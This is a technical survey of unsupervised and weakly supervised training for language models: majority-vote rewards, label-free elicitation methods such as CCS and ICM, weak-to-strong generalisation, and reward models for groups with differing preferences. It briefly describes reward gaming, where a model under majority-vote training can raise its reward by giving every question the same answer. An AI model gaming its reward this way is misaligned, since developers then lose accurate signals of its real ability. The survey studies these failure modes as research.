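Misdirection depends on error coherence, the degree to which wrong targets on different questions push the weights in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions add up like the steps of a random walk, so their total length grows with the square root of their number. The gold contributions share a direction, so beyond a few dozen questions their total grows almost in proportion to their number. For B questions, of which a share ε have wrong pseudo-labels,

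R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_e is the typical length of one question's error, and ρ_e is the average alignment between pairs of errors. The quantities s_g and ρ_g are defined the same way for gold contributions. The next table assumes that half the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, ρ_g is 0.02 and there is no shrinkage.

| Questions per step | Cosine with unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Cosine when ρ_e = 0.02 | Cosine when ρ_e = 0.10 |
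|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Larger batches bring the update arbitrarily close to the gold direction when the label errors are unrelated, even if half the labels are wrong, but they make the update worse when the errors strongly share a direction.

### Measurements on five models

Even two gold updates differ in direction if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into two halves and compared a majority update from one half with a gold update from the other. They used the cosine between gold updates from the two halves as a ceiling. To correct for the choice of questions, they divided the majority–gold cosine by the square root of the product of the gold–gold and majority–majority cosines. The result estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions, and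 sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

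At the start of training, updates based on majority answers were indistinguishable in direction from updates based on gold answers on all five models. The errors were no more aligned with each other than updates from a random reward were. The majority answer was wrong for 76 questions in Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. This happened because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

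The comparison leaves out questions on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because their gold update is zero. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. But if a model gives several different wrong answers to a question and no right one, a majority vote still rewards one of them, so in actual training such questions add error and no gold signal. They probably made up most of the AIME25 set on which Wang and colleagues' model collapsed, so the evidence that errors are harmless does not cover cases like that one.

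### Random flips and flips by a shared rule

To separate the number of errors from their coherence, Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped each reward at random with probability ε. A reward r then becomes, on average,

r · (1 − ε) + (1 − r) · ε = ε + (1 − 2ε) · r.

If each 0-or-1 reward is flipped at random with probability ε < 0.5, its expected value is ε plus 1 − 2ε times the gold reward. Subtracting the average reward for the question removes the constant ε, so the flips multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original length.

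In the other version, they flipped the same share of rewards according to response length, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This favours short responses on every question.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

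When the rule flipped about 30% of rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Accuracy would not show the difference, because both versions had the same number of wrong rewards. Other rewards that favour one kind of response also scored below 1. A trained reward model reached 0.98, and Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, reached 0.90.

Rahman and colleagues found that a model can tolerate many wrong labels over a whole training run. They replaced a random share of 2,048 gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question. With 30% of labels replaced, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% replaced, while Llama models got worse at 50%. A Qwen model also got worse at 50% on graph problems.

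Yet the general-purpose Qwen models that coped with 70% wrong labels failed under majority voting. One likely reason is that majority-vote labels change with the model's answers, so a model can earn more reward by giving every question the same answer. That would not have increased its reward in the first experiment, where the wrong labels were fixed.

However, fixing the pseudo-labels in advance may not solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues tried labels from the untrained model, which were nearly as accurate as fresh majority votes but reproduced much less of the update that gold labels would give.

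### How far the two accounts conflict

Wilson and colleagues' findings concern an early stage of training, while He and colleagues' collapses mostly came much later.

| Study | Training run | Length | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, 256 questions per step | 20 steps | Direction of updates | Close to gold throughout, apart from a noisy reading at step 10 |
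| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 64 questions per step | About 260 steps, longer in some runs | Accuracy on other problems | Rise, then fall |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems | More than 500 steps | Accuracy on other problems | Rise, then collapse |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 30 problems | 240 passes | Accuracy on the same problems | Agreement near 100%, accuracy zero |

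Five Qwen models took between 160 and 383 steps to collapse with He and colleagues' default settings. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, covering 5,120 questions, as many as He and colleagues covered in 80 steps. Whether measured in steps or questions, the run ended before a collapse would be expected, although a Llama and an OLMo model in He and colleagues' comparison collapsed after about 40 steps.

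After only 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on gold labels. The accuracy of a 64-vote majority rose by only 2.6 points with majority votes, from 74.7%, compared with 9.9 points with gold labels. Training on majority votes therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Most of its benefit came from making single answers agree with the majority, as expected from sharpening.

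Sharpening alone cannot explain all of the improvement. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 of 134 majority answers were wrong before training. After 20 steps, 13 of those 66 were right, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something useful from other problems.

Training on majority votes also showed early signs of trouble. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points when the model trained on majority votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 when it trained on gold labels. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold updates. This weak shared direction made the errors accumulate slightly faster than a random walk over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured. The questions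 they left out may also have widened the gap between the two runs.

Researchers disagree more seriously about training data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, and expect errors to accumulate when a model revisits the same ones. He and colleagues found that training on small sets remained stable through hundreds of repetitions, while training on large ones led to collapse. The reward may explain why, since a question no longer changes the model once all its rollouts agree. A set of 32 questions soon reaches this point, and training nearly stops. A large set still has questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the model keeps changing.

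A model that gave the same answer to every question would be an extreme case of error coherence, because the same change to the weights would raise the reward on all of them. If one stock answer wins the vote on a few questions, training could make it more common on others, where it might win too. This would explain how errors that cancel early in training could later cause a collapse. That explanation is a conjecture, because neither Wilson and colleagues nor He and colleagues tracked error coherence through a run that collapsed. If coherence rose before accuracy fell, cancellation and collapse would be earlier and later stages of the same process.

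## Getting true labels from what a language model already knows

Label-free elicitation looks for labels that fit together across many questions, whereas a majority vote compares a model's answers to one question. It aims to get correct labels on tasks that people cannot check. On small, clean data sets, it has matched training on gold labels. But labels can also fit together because they follow something other than the truth, such as the political leaning of each statement, and no method has reliably avoided this.

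### Answers that nobody can check

Human reviewers cannot reliably judge whether a million lines of complicated code written by an assistant are safe to run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that a model able to write such code should also represent internally whether the code does what the user wanted. The model would then need no new skill, and training would only need to draw that information out. Saying that a model "knows" an answer means only that some way of prompting it, training it or reading its internal state reliably yields the right answer. The difficulty is finding such a method without gold labels.

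Burns, Ye and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022 with contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote each claim in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A language model turns each version into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs a probability that the version is true. If the probabilities for the two versions are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the claim is

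(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and do the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could get a low loss just by detecting the last word. The loss uses no labels, so it cannot determine which answer means "true", the same ambiguity as with unlabelled clusters. A worse problem is that CCS can end up detecting whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt, as Farquhar and others showed in 2023, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

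### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that the model can predict from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set D of labelled examples the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute each term, ICM puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of the sum relative to the contradictions.

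Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are sixteen ways to mark these true or false, and only four avoid contradiction. Two of the four apply mixed standards, for instance by favouring honesty but also cheating, which lowers their score because the model cannot easily predict one label from another. The other two are the correct labelling and its exact reverse. The reverse scores lower because the model learned what "harmless" means in pretraining. Unlike in the e-mail example, gold labels are therefore not needed to tell which label is which.

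The rules about contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than B, B is not better than A. Without these rules, ICM can get a high score by giving every example the same label. Without them, it almost always did so on one data set of paired responses, but rarely on a set of factual questions.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM improves one step by step.

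1. Give about eight random examples random labels, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get a much higher chance.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
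5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T). Then go back to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from bad initial labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Starting with every example labelled at random worked much worse, and often left the search stuck.

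### Relabelling and retraining

ICM puts all the labelled examples in one prompt, so it cannot handle large sets of long documents. Wen and colleagues therefore developed a version that uses fine-tuning instead of the prompt.

1. Label every example with the pretrained model. Within each group of logically linked examples, keep the most confident label and make the others agree with it.
2. Split the examples into several parts, keeping linked ones together.
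3. For each part, fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other parts, then use that copy to relabel the part it has not seen. Resolve contradictions as before.
4. Merge the new labels, train the model on all of them, and repeat from step 2.

This is self-training with pseudo-labels, except that each copy relabels only examples left out of its own fine-tuning, to guard against confirmation bias. In the published algorithm, the separation is complete only in the first round, because step 4 trains the shared model on every label and the next round's copies start from that model.

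### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows test accuracy for models that learned from each source of labels, and for the best CCS probe.

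| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on three tasks. It also beat human labels on Alpaca, but that result is less impressive because the training labels came from one annotator per example, while the test labels came from a majority of four. The blog task is closer to the problem that motivates the method, since five human annotators scored only 60% on it.

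To check whether Llama tolerates label errors, the researchers randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy. Models did clearly better with ICM's labels, although random errors had done less harm than systematic ones in the reward-flipping experiment. This is probably because ICM's mistakes follow a concept close to the intended one, which the model can easily learn and apply to new examples.

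The most ambitious test was training a reward model, which scores outputs by how well they meet a goal. The relabel-and-retrain version used 5,000 unlabelled pairs of responses to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which averaged 79% accuracy on the RewardBench comparisons. That was about 6% better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels.

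The team then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with the label-free reward model and one with its human-supervised counterpart. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The label-free one did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from the reward model used in production for Claude 4 Opus, so the experiment measures agreement with that model's preferences. The label-free process still involved human input, because people wrote the statement to be judged: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B."

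### A simpler loop does almost as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues studied which parts of ICM mattered. They dropped the search and kept a loop called iterated few-shot bootstrapping.

1. Have the pretrained model label a random batch of examples, with no worked examples in the prompt.
2. Put some of that batch into a new prompt with their predicted labels, half of them "true" and half "false".
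3. Label a fresh batch with that prompt, and use the results as the examples for the next round.

Two rounds were usually enough, the first with eight examples in the prompt and the second with up to 128. When the researchers also resolved contradictions between rounds, the loop recovered 83–100% of the accuracy gap between an unaided prompt and one full of gold labels. Fine-tuning on its labels recovered 91–99%. Even prompts with random labels recovered 53–93%, because examples show a task's topic and format regardless of their labels. Matching gold labels on these data sets is therefore not a very demanding test.

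The results also depend on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten points. The label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. They attribute this to the model learning something new from so many gold labels, which elicitation cannot achieve.

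They also found problems with ICM itself. On TruthfulQA, its consistency check used the gold labels to decide which answers had to agree. For example, the listed answers to one question, about the biggest European city that does not host a national government, include London, Rome and Moscow. The check forced all the wrong answers to share a label, so one obviously false answer determined the labels of the others. This leak probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues report only moderately lower accuracy on TruthfulQA without the check.

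Reproducing the method was harder. With the published code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Wen and colleagues had reported that one of their own team replicated the method successfully with different code and a different model, so ICM does not always fail. But a user without gold labels could not have known to stop at 75%. The search is also slow, because checking one label means recomputing the probability of every other label. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

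### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that fit together be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer in terms of compression. Suppose a model answers a list of questions in order and sees its earlier answers each time. The coherence of the answers is

log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole list. Its negative is the number of bits that an ideal compression program, using the model's predictions, would need to store the answers, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

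In their example, a model gives a 30% probability to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 70% is split equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or some other sauce and the fries get ketchup or some other sauce. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for either food on its own, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, and takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard with ketchup or any of the other combinations. Choosing the most likely sauce for each food separately would therefore miss the most coherent pair.

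ICM's sum differs slightly because it conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. In the sauce example, this gives the mayonnaise pair a perfect score of zero because each choice implies the other, and it would do so even if only 1% of people liked mayonnaise.

Qiu and colleagues link short descriptions to accuracy with a bound. Suppose a set of answers takes L bits to describe, and N of the questions, chosen at random, have gold labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on those N by at most

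√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

For a 100-bit description and δ = 0.05, the bound is 32 percentage points with 1,000 gold labels and 10 points with 10,000. It gives no guarantee without gold labels. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already carries information from its training data, and that this information can take the place of gold labels. They prove that a pretrained model is the best available basis for measuring description length in a certain worst-case sense, but caution that they have not compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple answers. It remains a conjecture that coherence can fully replace gold labels.

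Their experiments are small. On sets of 100 maths problems, repeatedly resampling each answer given the others raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Some preliminary runs collapsed, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using only the original prompt.

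One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that most coherent falsehoods clash with the pretraining data and so take more bits to describe. This answer works for isolated falsehoods but less well for widely shared mistakes that agree with each other, and the training text will contain many of these. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such methods to extract superhuman knowledge.

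### Why the most salient concept wins

A concept is salient to a model if the model readily picks it up from examples and applies it with confidence. A rough calculation shows how a salient concept can displace the one in the prompt. If N labels follow some concept, their description takes about

log₂(1 / probability of the concept given the prompt) + N · (bits per label once the concept is known).

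The prompt affects only the first part, which does not grow with N. Suppose a prompt asks whether political statements are true, and this makes truth a thousand times more probable than political leaning as the concept behind the labels, an advantage of ten bits. If the model can predict a statement's leaning with 95% confidence but its truth with only 80%, each label takes 0.07 bits under leaning and 0.32 under truth. After 41 statements, the labels that follow political leaning have the shorter description. More unlabelled data then favours the wrong labels more strongly, just as it does for a misspecified mixture.

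Canavan and colleagues found this kind of failure with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used LIAR, a collection of statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political stance. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave labels that mostly matched the stance. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched stance better than accuracy. Similarly, when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments from news sites, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

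To measure the damage on a task where elicitation normally works, the researchers added irrelevant features to pairs of GSM8K solutions.

| Added feature | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt reports that a professor agrees with one solution | More than 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

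The professor was right half the time, so the endorsement carried no information. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement did the most harm because agreement with a stated opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They tested bootstrapping because ICM was too expensive to run, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

Elicitation also fails if the wanted concept is not salient at all. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or the prompt could reveal the preference.

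### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most test sets for elicitation contain about as many true claims as false ones, unlike real searches for rare problems. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training set and scored each method by how often it rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from the unlabelled data scored above 0.75.

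In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that scores were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, because of salient features such as length. On GSM8K, CCS did significantly worse than usual when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

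Their third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences within the maths. This share is 50% if the method treats both kinds of claim alike and approaches 100% if it gives extreme scores only to the maths. No label-free method reached 60% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, even though some separated right from wrong solutions well. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to tell maths from politics, which is a consistent distinction but doesn't help identify correct answers.

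### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

If the most salient concept is the wrong one, the right one might be second or tenth. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 probes, each reading a different direction in the activations. Their methods for weighting the probes included agreement with the rest of the group and accuracy on an easy task with gold labels, where statements said which of two numbers was larger. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that followed the facts more than political stance on LIAR, but they did not do so on the news comments.

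Researchers can also train a probe directly on the easy task, hoping that whatever separates true from false statements about numbers also separates them elsewhere. This probe is not trained on the unlabelled data, so imbalance in that data cannot affect it. On the malware task it scored 0.87 with the larger Llama, the best result on unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Adding the CCS loss to this training sometimes helped, but no combination dealt reliably with all three problems. A few easy gold labels supply outside information about which concept is wanted, but they cannot guarantee that the model represents truth the same way for arithmetic and for politics.

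### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Sometimes labels for the real task exist but contain mistakes, because the person or model that supplied them is less capable than the student. Burns and colleagues simulated this at OpenAI in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

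(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on gold labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores zero.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a confidence term raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, and no technique worked in every setting.

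The confidence term is a form of self-training. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, point out that in its simplest form it changes the target to

(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own hardened prediction.

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the weak label gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true, and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student down to 0.3. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, so the student can settle there and still classify the claim as true, contrary to the weak label. With α = 0.2 the target is 0.44, so the student falls below the threshold. Its hardened prediction then flips to 0, which lowers the target to 0.24, and the student settles there.

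A large α therefore preserves the student's disagreements with the weak labels, whether they are corrections or mistakes, so it matters when α becomes large. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* describes a schedule in which α rises steadily from zero, so that the student learns the task from the weak labels before it starts to rely on its own predictions. The threshold for hardening those predictions can matter too. EleutherAI set it to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, which makes about half of the hardened labels positive and would work badly in a search for rare malware.

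The student tends to start copying the supervisor as training goes on. EleutherAI note that in some of the original experiments the student's accuracy against gold labels had begun to fall by the end. They explain that the pretrained student starts with a prior that favours the truth, but the weak labels fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth. As with political leaning, the initial advantage is fixed, while every additional weak label adds evidence for the supervisor's habits.

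Attempts to delay this have had modest results. In the replication, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with eight billion. The confidence term helped on 16 of 21 data sets, but the average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Relabelling the training data with the student and then training a fresh copy did not consistently help. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight benefit from the confidence term on models of the GPT-2 family, and a more consistent one from reversing the cross-entropy loss, so that the student's probabilities weight the logarithms of the weak labels. A weak label of 0.5 pulls a confident student back towards 0.5 under the ordinary loss but has no effect under the reversed loss, which may be why the student copies less of the supervisor's uncertainty.

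A strong model could be more likely to copy human mistakes than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have detailed representations of human behaviour, so "what a person would say" could be a highly salient concept. The students in their experiments, by contrast, may have had no ready-made representation of a weak model's errors. The students' pretraining data also included human-level answers to similar tasks, which would not be available for questions no human has answered.

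## Learning a reward model when few preferences are labelled

Which of two assistant replies is better depends on the reader, whereas a maths problem has a right answer even if nobody knows it. Developers therefore learn this kind of objective from people's choices. These choices take time to collect and vary between people. Expectation-maximisation can sort people into groups with different preferences, and self-training can extend a small set of choices to new replies. Both have worked in experiments, but the same choices may fit several quite different explanations, and a mistake in a learned preference is hard to notice.

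### From comparisons to an objective

Developers usually show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

People choose A over B 73% of the time if A scores one point more, and 95% of the time if it scores three points more. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages.

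Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples. This gives the reference model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to choose, and fit a reward model that gives their choices as high a probability as possible.
3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

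In step 2, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal trained model Q multiplies the reference probability P(y) of each response by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales, as in the derivation for majority-vote rewards. Solving for the score gives

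r(y) = β · log(Q(y) / P(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one response's score from another's cancels it. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits Q directly to people's choices.

### What a pooled model prefers

Both methods assume that everyone would give the same scores. The Dawid–Skene model would not help, because it treats disagreement as error about one shared truth. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who score summaries by length.

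| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against long ones and 50.3% against short ones, so a model fitted to everyone's choices ranks them first. When choosing between long and medium, type A strongly prefers long and has a 95% chance of choosing it, while B and C mildly prefer medium and each have a 73% chance of choosing it, so the two mild preferences outweigh the strong one. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

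The pooled ranking also depends on which responses the developer compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each option would appear as the alternative. Even with unlimited data, the ranking could change on 306 questions and the top choice on 136.

Pooling everyone's preferences into one reward model serves small groups worst. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between a group's own reward model and the pooled one, and this bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. They illustrate it with film reviews, where a majority of simulated people preferred positive text and a minority preferred short text. The model trained on their pooled choices wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

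### One reward function per group

If the developer knew which group each person belonged to, she could fit a separate reward model to each group. If she doesn't know, she can treat group membership as a latent variable and use EM to estimate it together with the rewards.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2011 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Drivers on the same road may have different intentions, such as arriving quickly or avoiding other cars, so a single reward function fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. The algorithm estimates the probability that each recorded path came from each intention, then refits each intention's reward function to the paths, weighted by those probabilities.

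The version for preferences replaces paths with people. Here ηₖ is the share of people in group k, and Pₖ(choice) is the probability that group k's reward model gives to a choice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses these two steps in its EM-DPO algorithm.

1. E-step: for each person i, multiply the probabilities of all her choices under each group's model. The responsibility of group k is γᵢₖ ∝ ηₖ · Pₖ(first choice) · Pₖ(second choice) · …, scaled so that the responsibilities for a person add up to 1.
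2. M-step: set ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all people. Then refit group k's model to everyone's choices, with each of person i's choices weighted by γᵢₖ.

Suppose the current models imply that one group picks the shorter of two replies 80% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and that the groups are equally large. If a woman picks the shorter reply in three comparisons out of four, her choices have a likelihood of 0.8³ · 0.2 = 0.102 under the first model and 0.3³ · 0.7 = 0.019 under the second. The groups' responsibilities for her are therefore 0.84 and 0.16, so each of her four choices counts mostly towards the first group. If she had made only one comparison and picked the shorter reply, the first group's responsibility would have been 0.73.

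EM-DPO fits one language model per group by weighted DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues start it from a k-means clustering. Chakraborty and colleagues instead fit one reward model per group. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, this method assigns each person to a single group, so it is closer to hard EM. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) proves that a related algorithm converges under smoothness conditions, but only to a stationary point, as with ordinary EM.

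One test of EM-DPO used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 simulated training users answered 32 questions according to their country's polling figures, but the algorithm did not see which country they came from. The best-suited model for each country, chosen from the resulting set, had an average accuracy of 73.5% over the four countries, compared with 73.0% for one DPO model trained on all users and 74.0% for models trained with the countries known. Accuracy rose most for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%.

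The average gain was therefore only half a point, although there was little room for improvement. EM-DPO did produce a much larger reward margin (the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers) than the single model, and a larger one than even the models trained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that EM found structure within the countries. But a larger margin with almost the same accuracy may also mean that the models only became more confident.

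### Combining the groups again

A developer who cannot tell which group a new user belongs to needs one model for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the model with the highest average score in its lowest-scoring group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) extends this approach to groups that share some preferences. However, *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing several reward models makes training unstable and compute-intensive.

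Shirali and colleagues' theory implies a more basic problem: comparisons do not fix the zero point of a group's scores, so the lowest score across groups is not well defined. Suppose one group gives replies A and B scores of 4 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 2. The lowest score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Adding ten points to both of the second group's scores leaves that group's choices unchanged, but the lowest scores become 4 for A and 2 for B, so A wins. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this ambiguity. They prefer the plain average, but add that how to choose the weights is a social and political question.

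Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much a group loses compared with the model that suits it best. Regret is a difference between two scores from the same group, so the zero point of the group's scores cancels out. In the polling experiment, the worst-off group's regret fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

### Opposed groups that look indifferent

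EM can separate groups only if the differences between them affect the overall distribution of choices. Suppose half of a population likes long replies exactly as much as the other half dislikes them, and each person makes one comparison. If the first half picks the longer reply with probability p, the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. Overall, people pick the longer reply half the time, for any pair of replies and any strength of preference. A population with no interest in length would produce the same data, so even an unlimited number of people would not be enough to tell the two populations apart.

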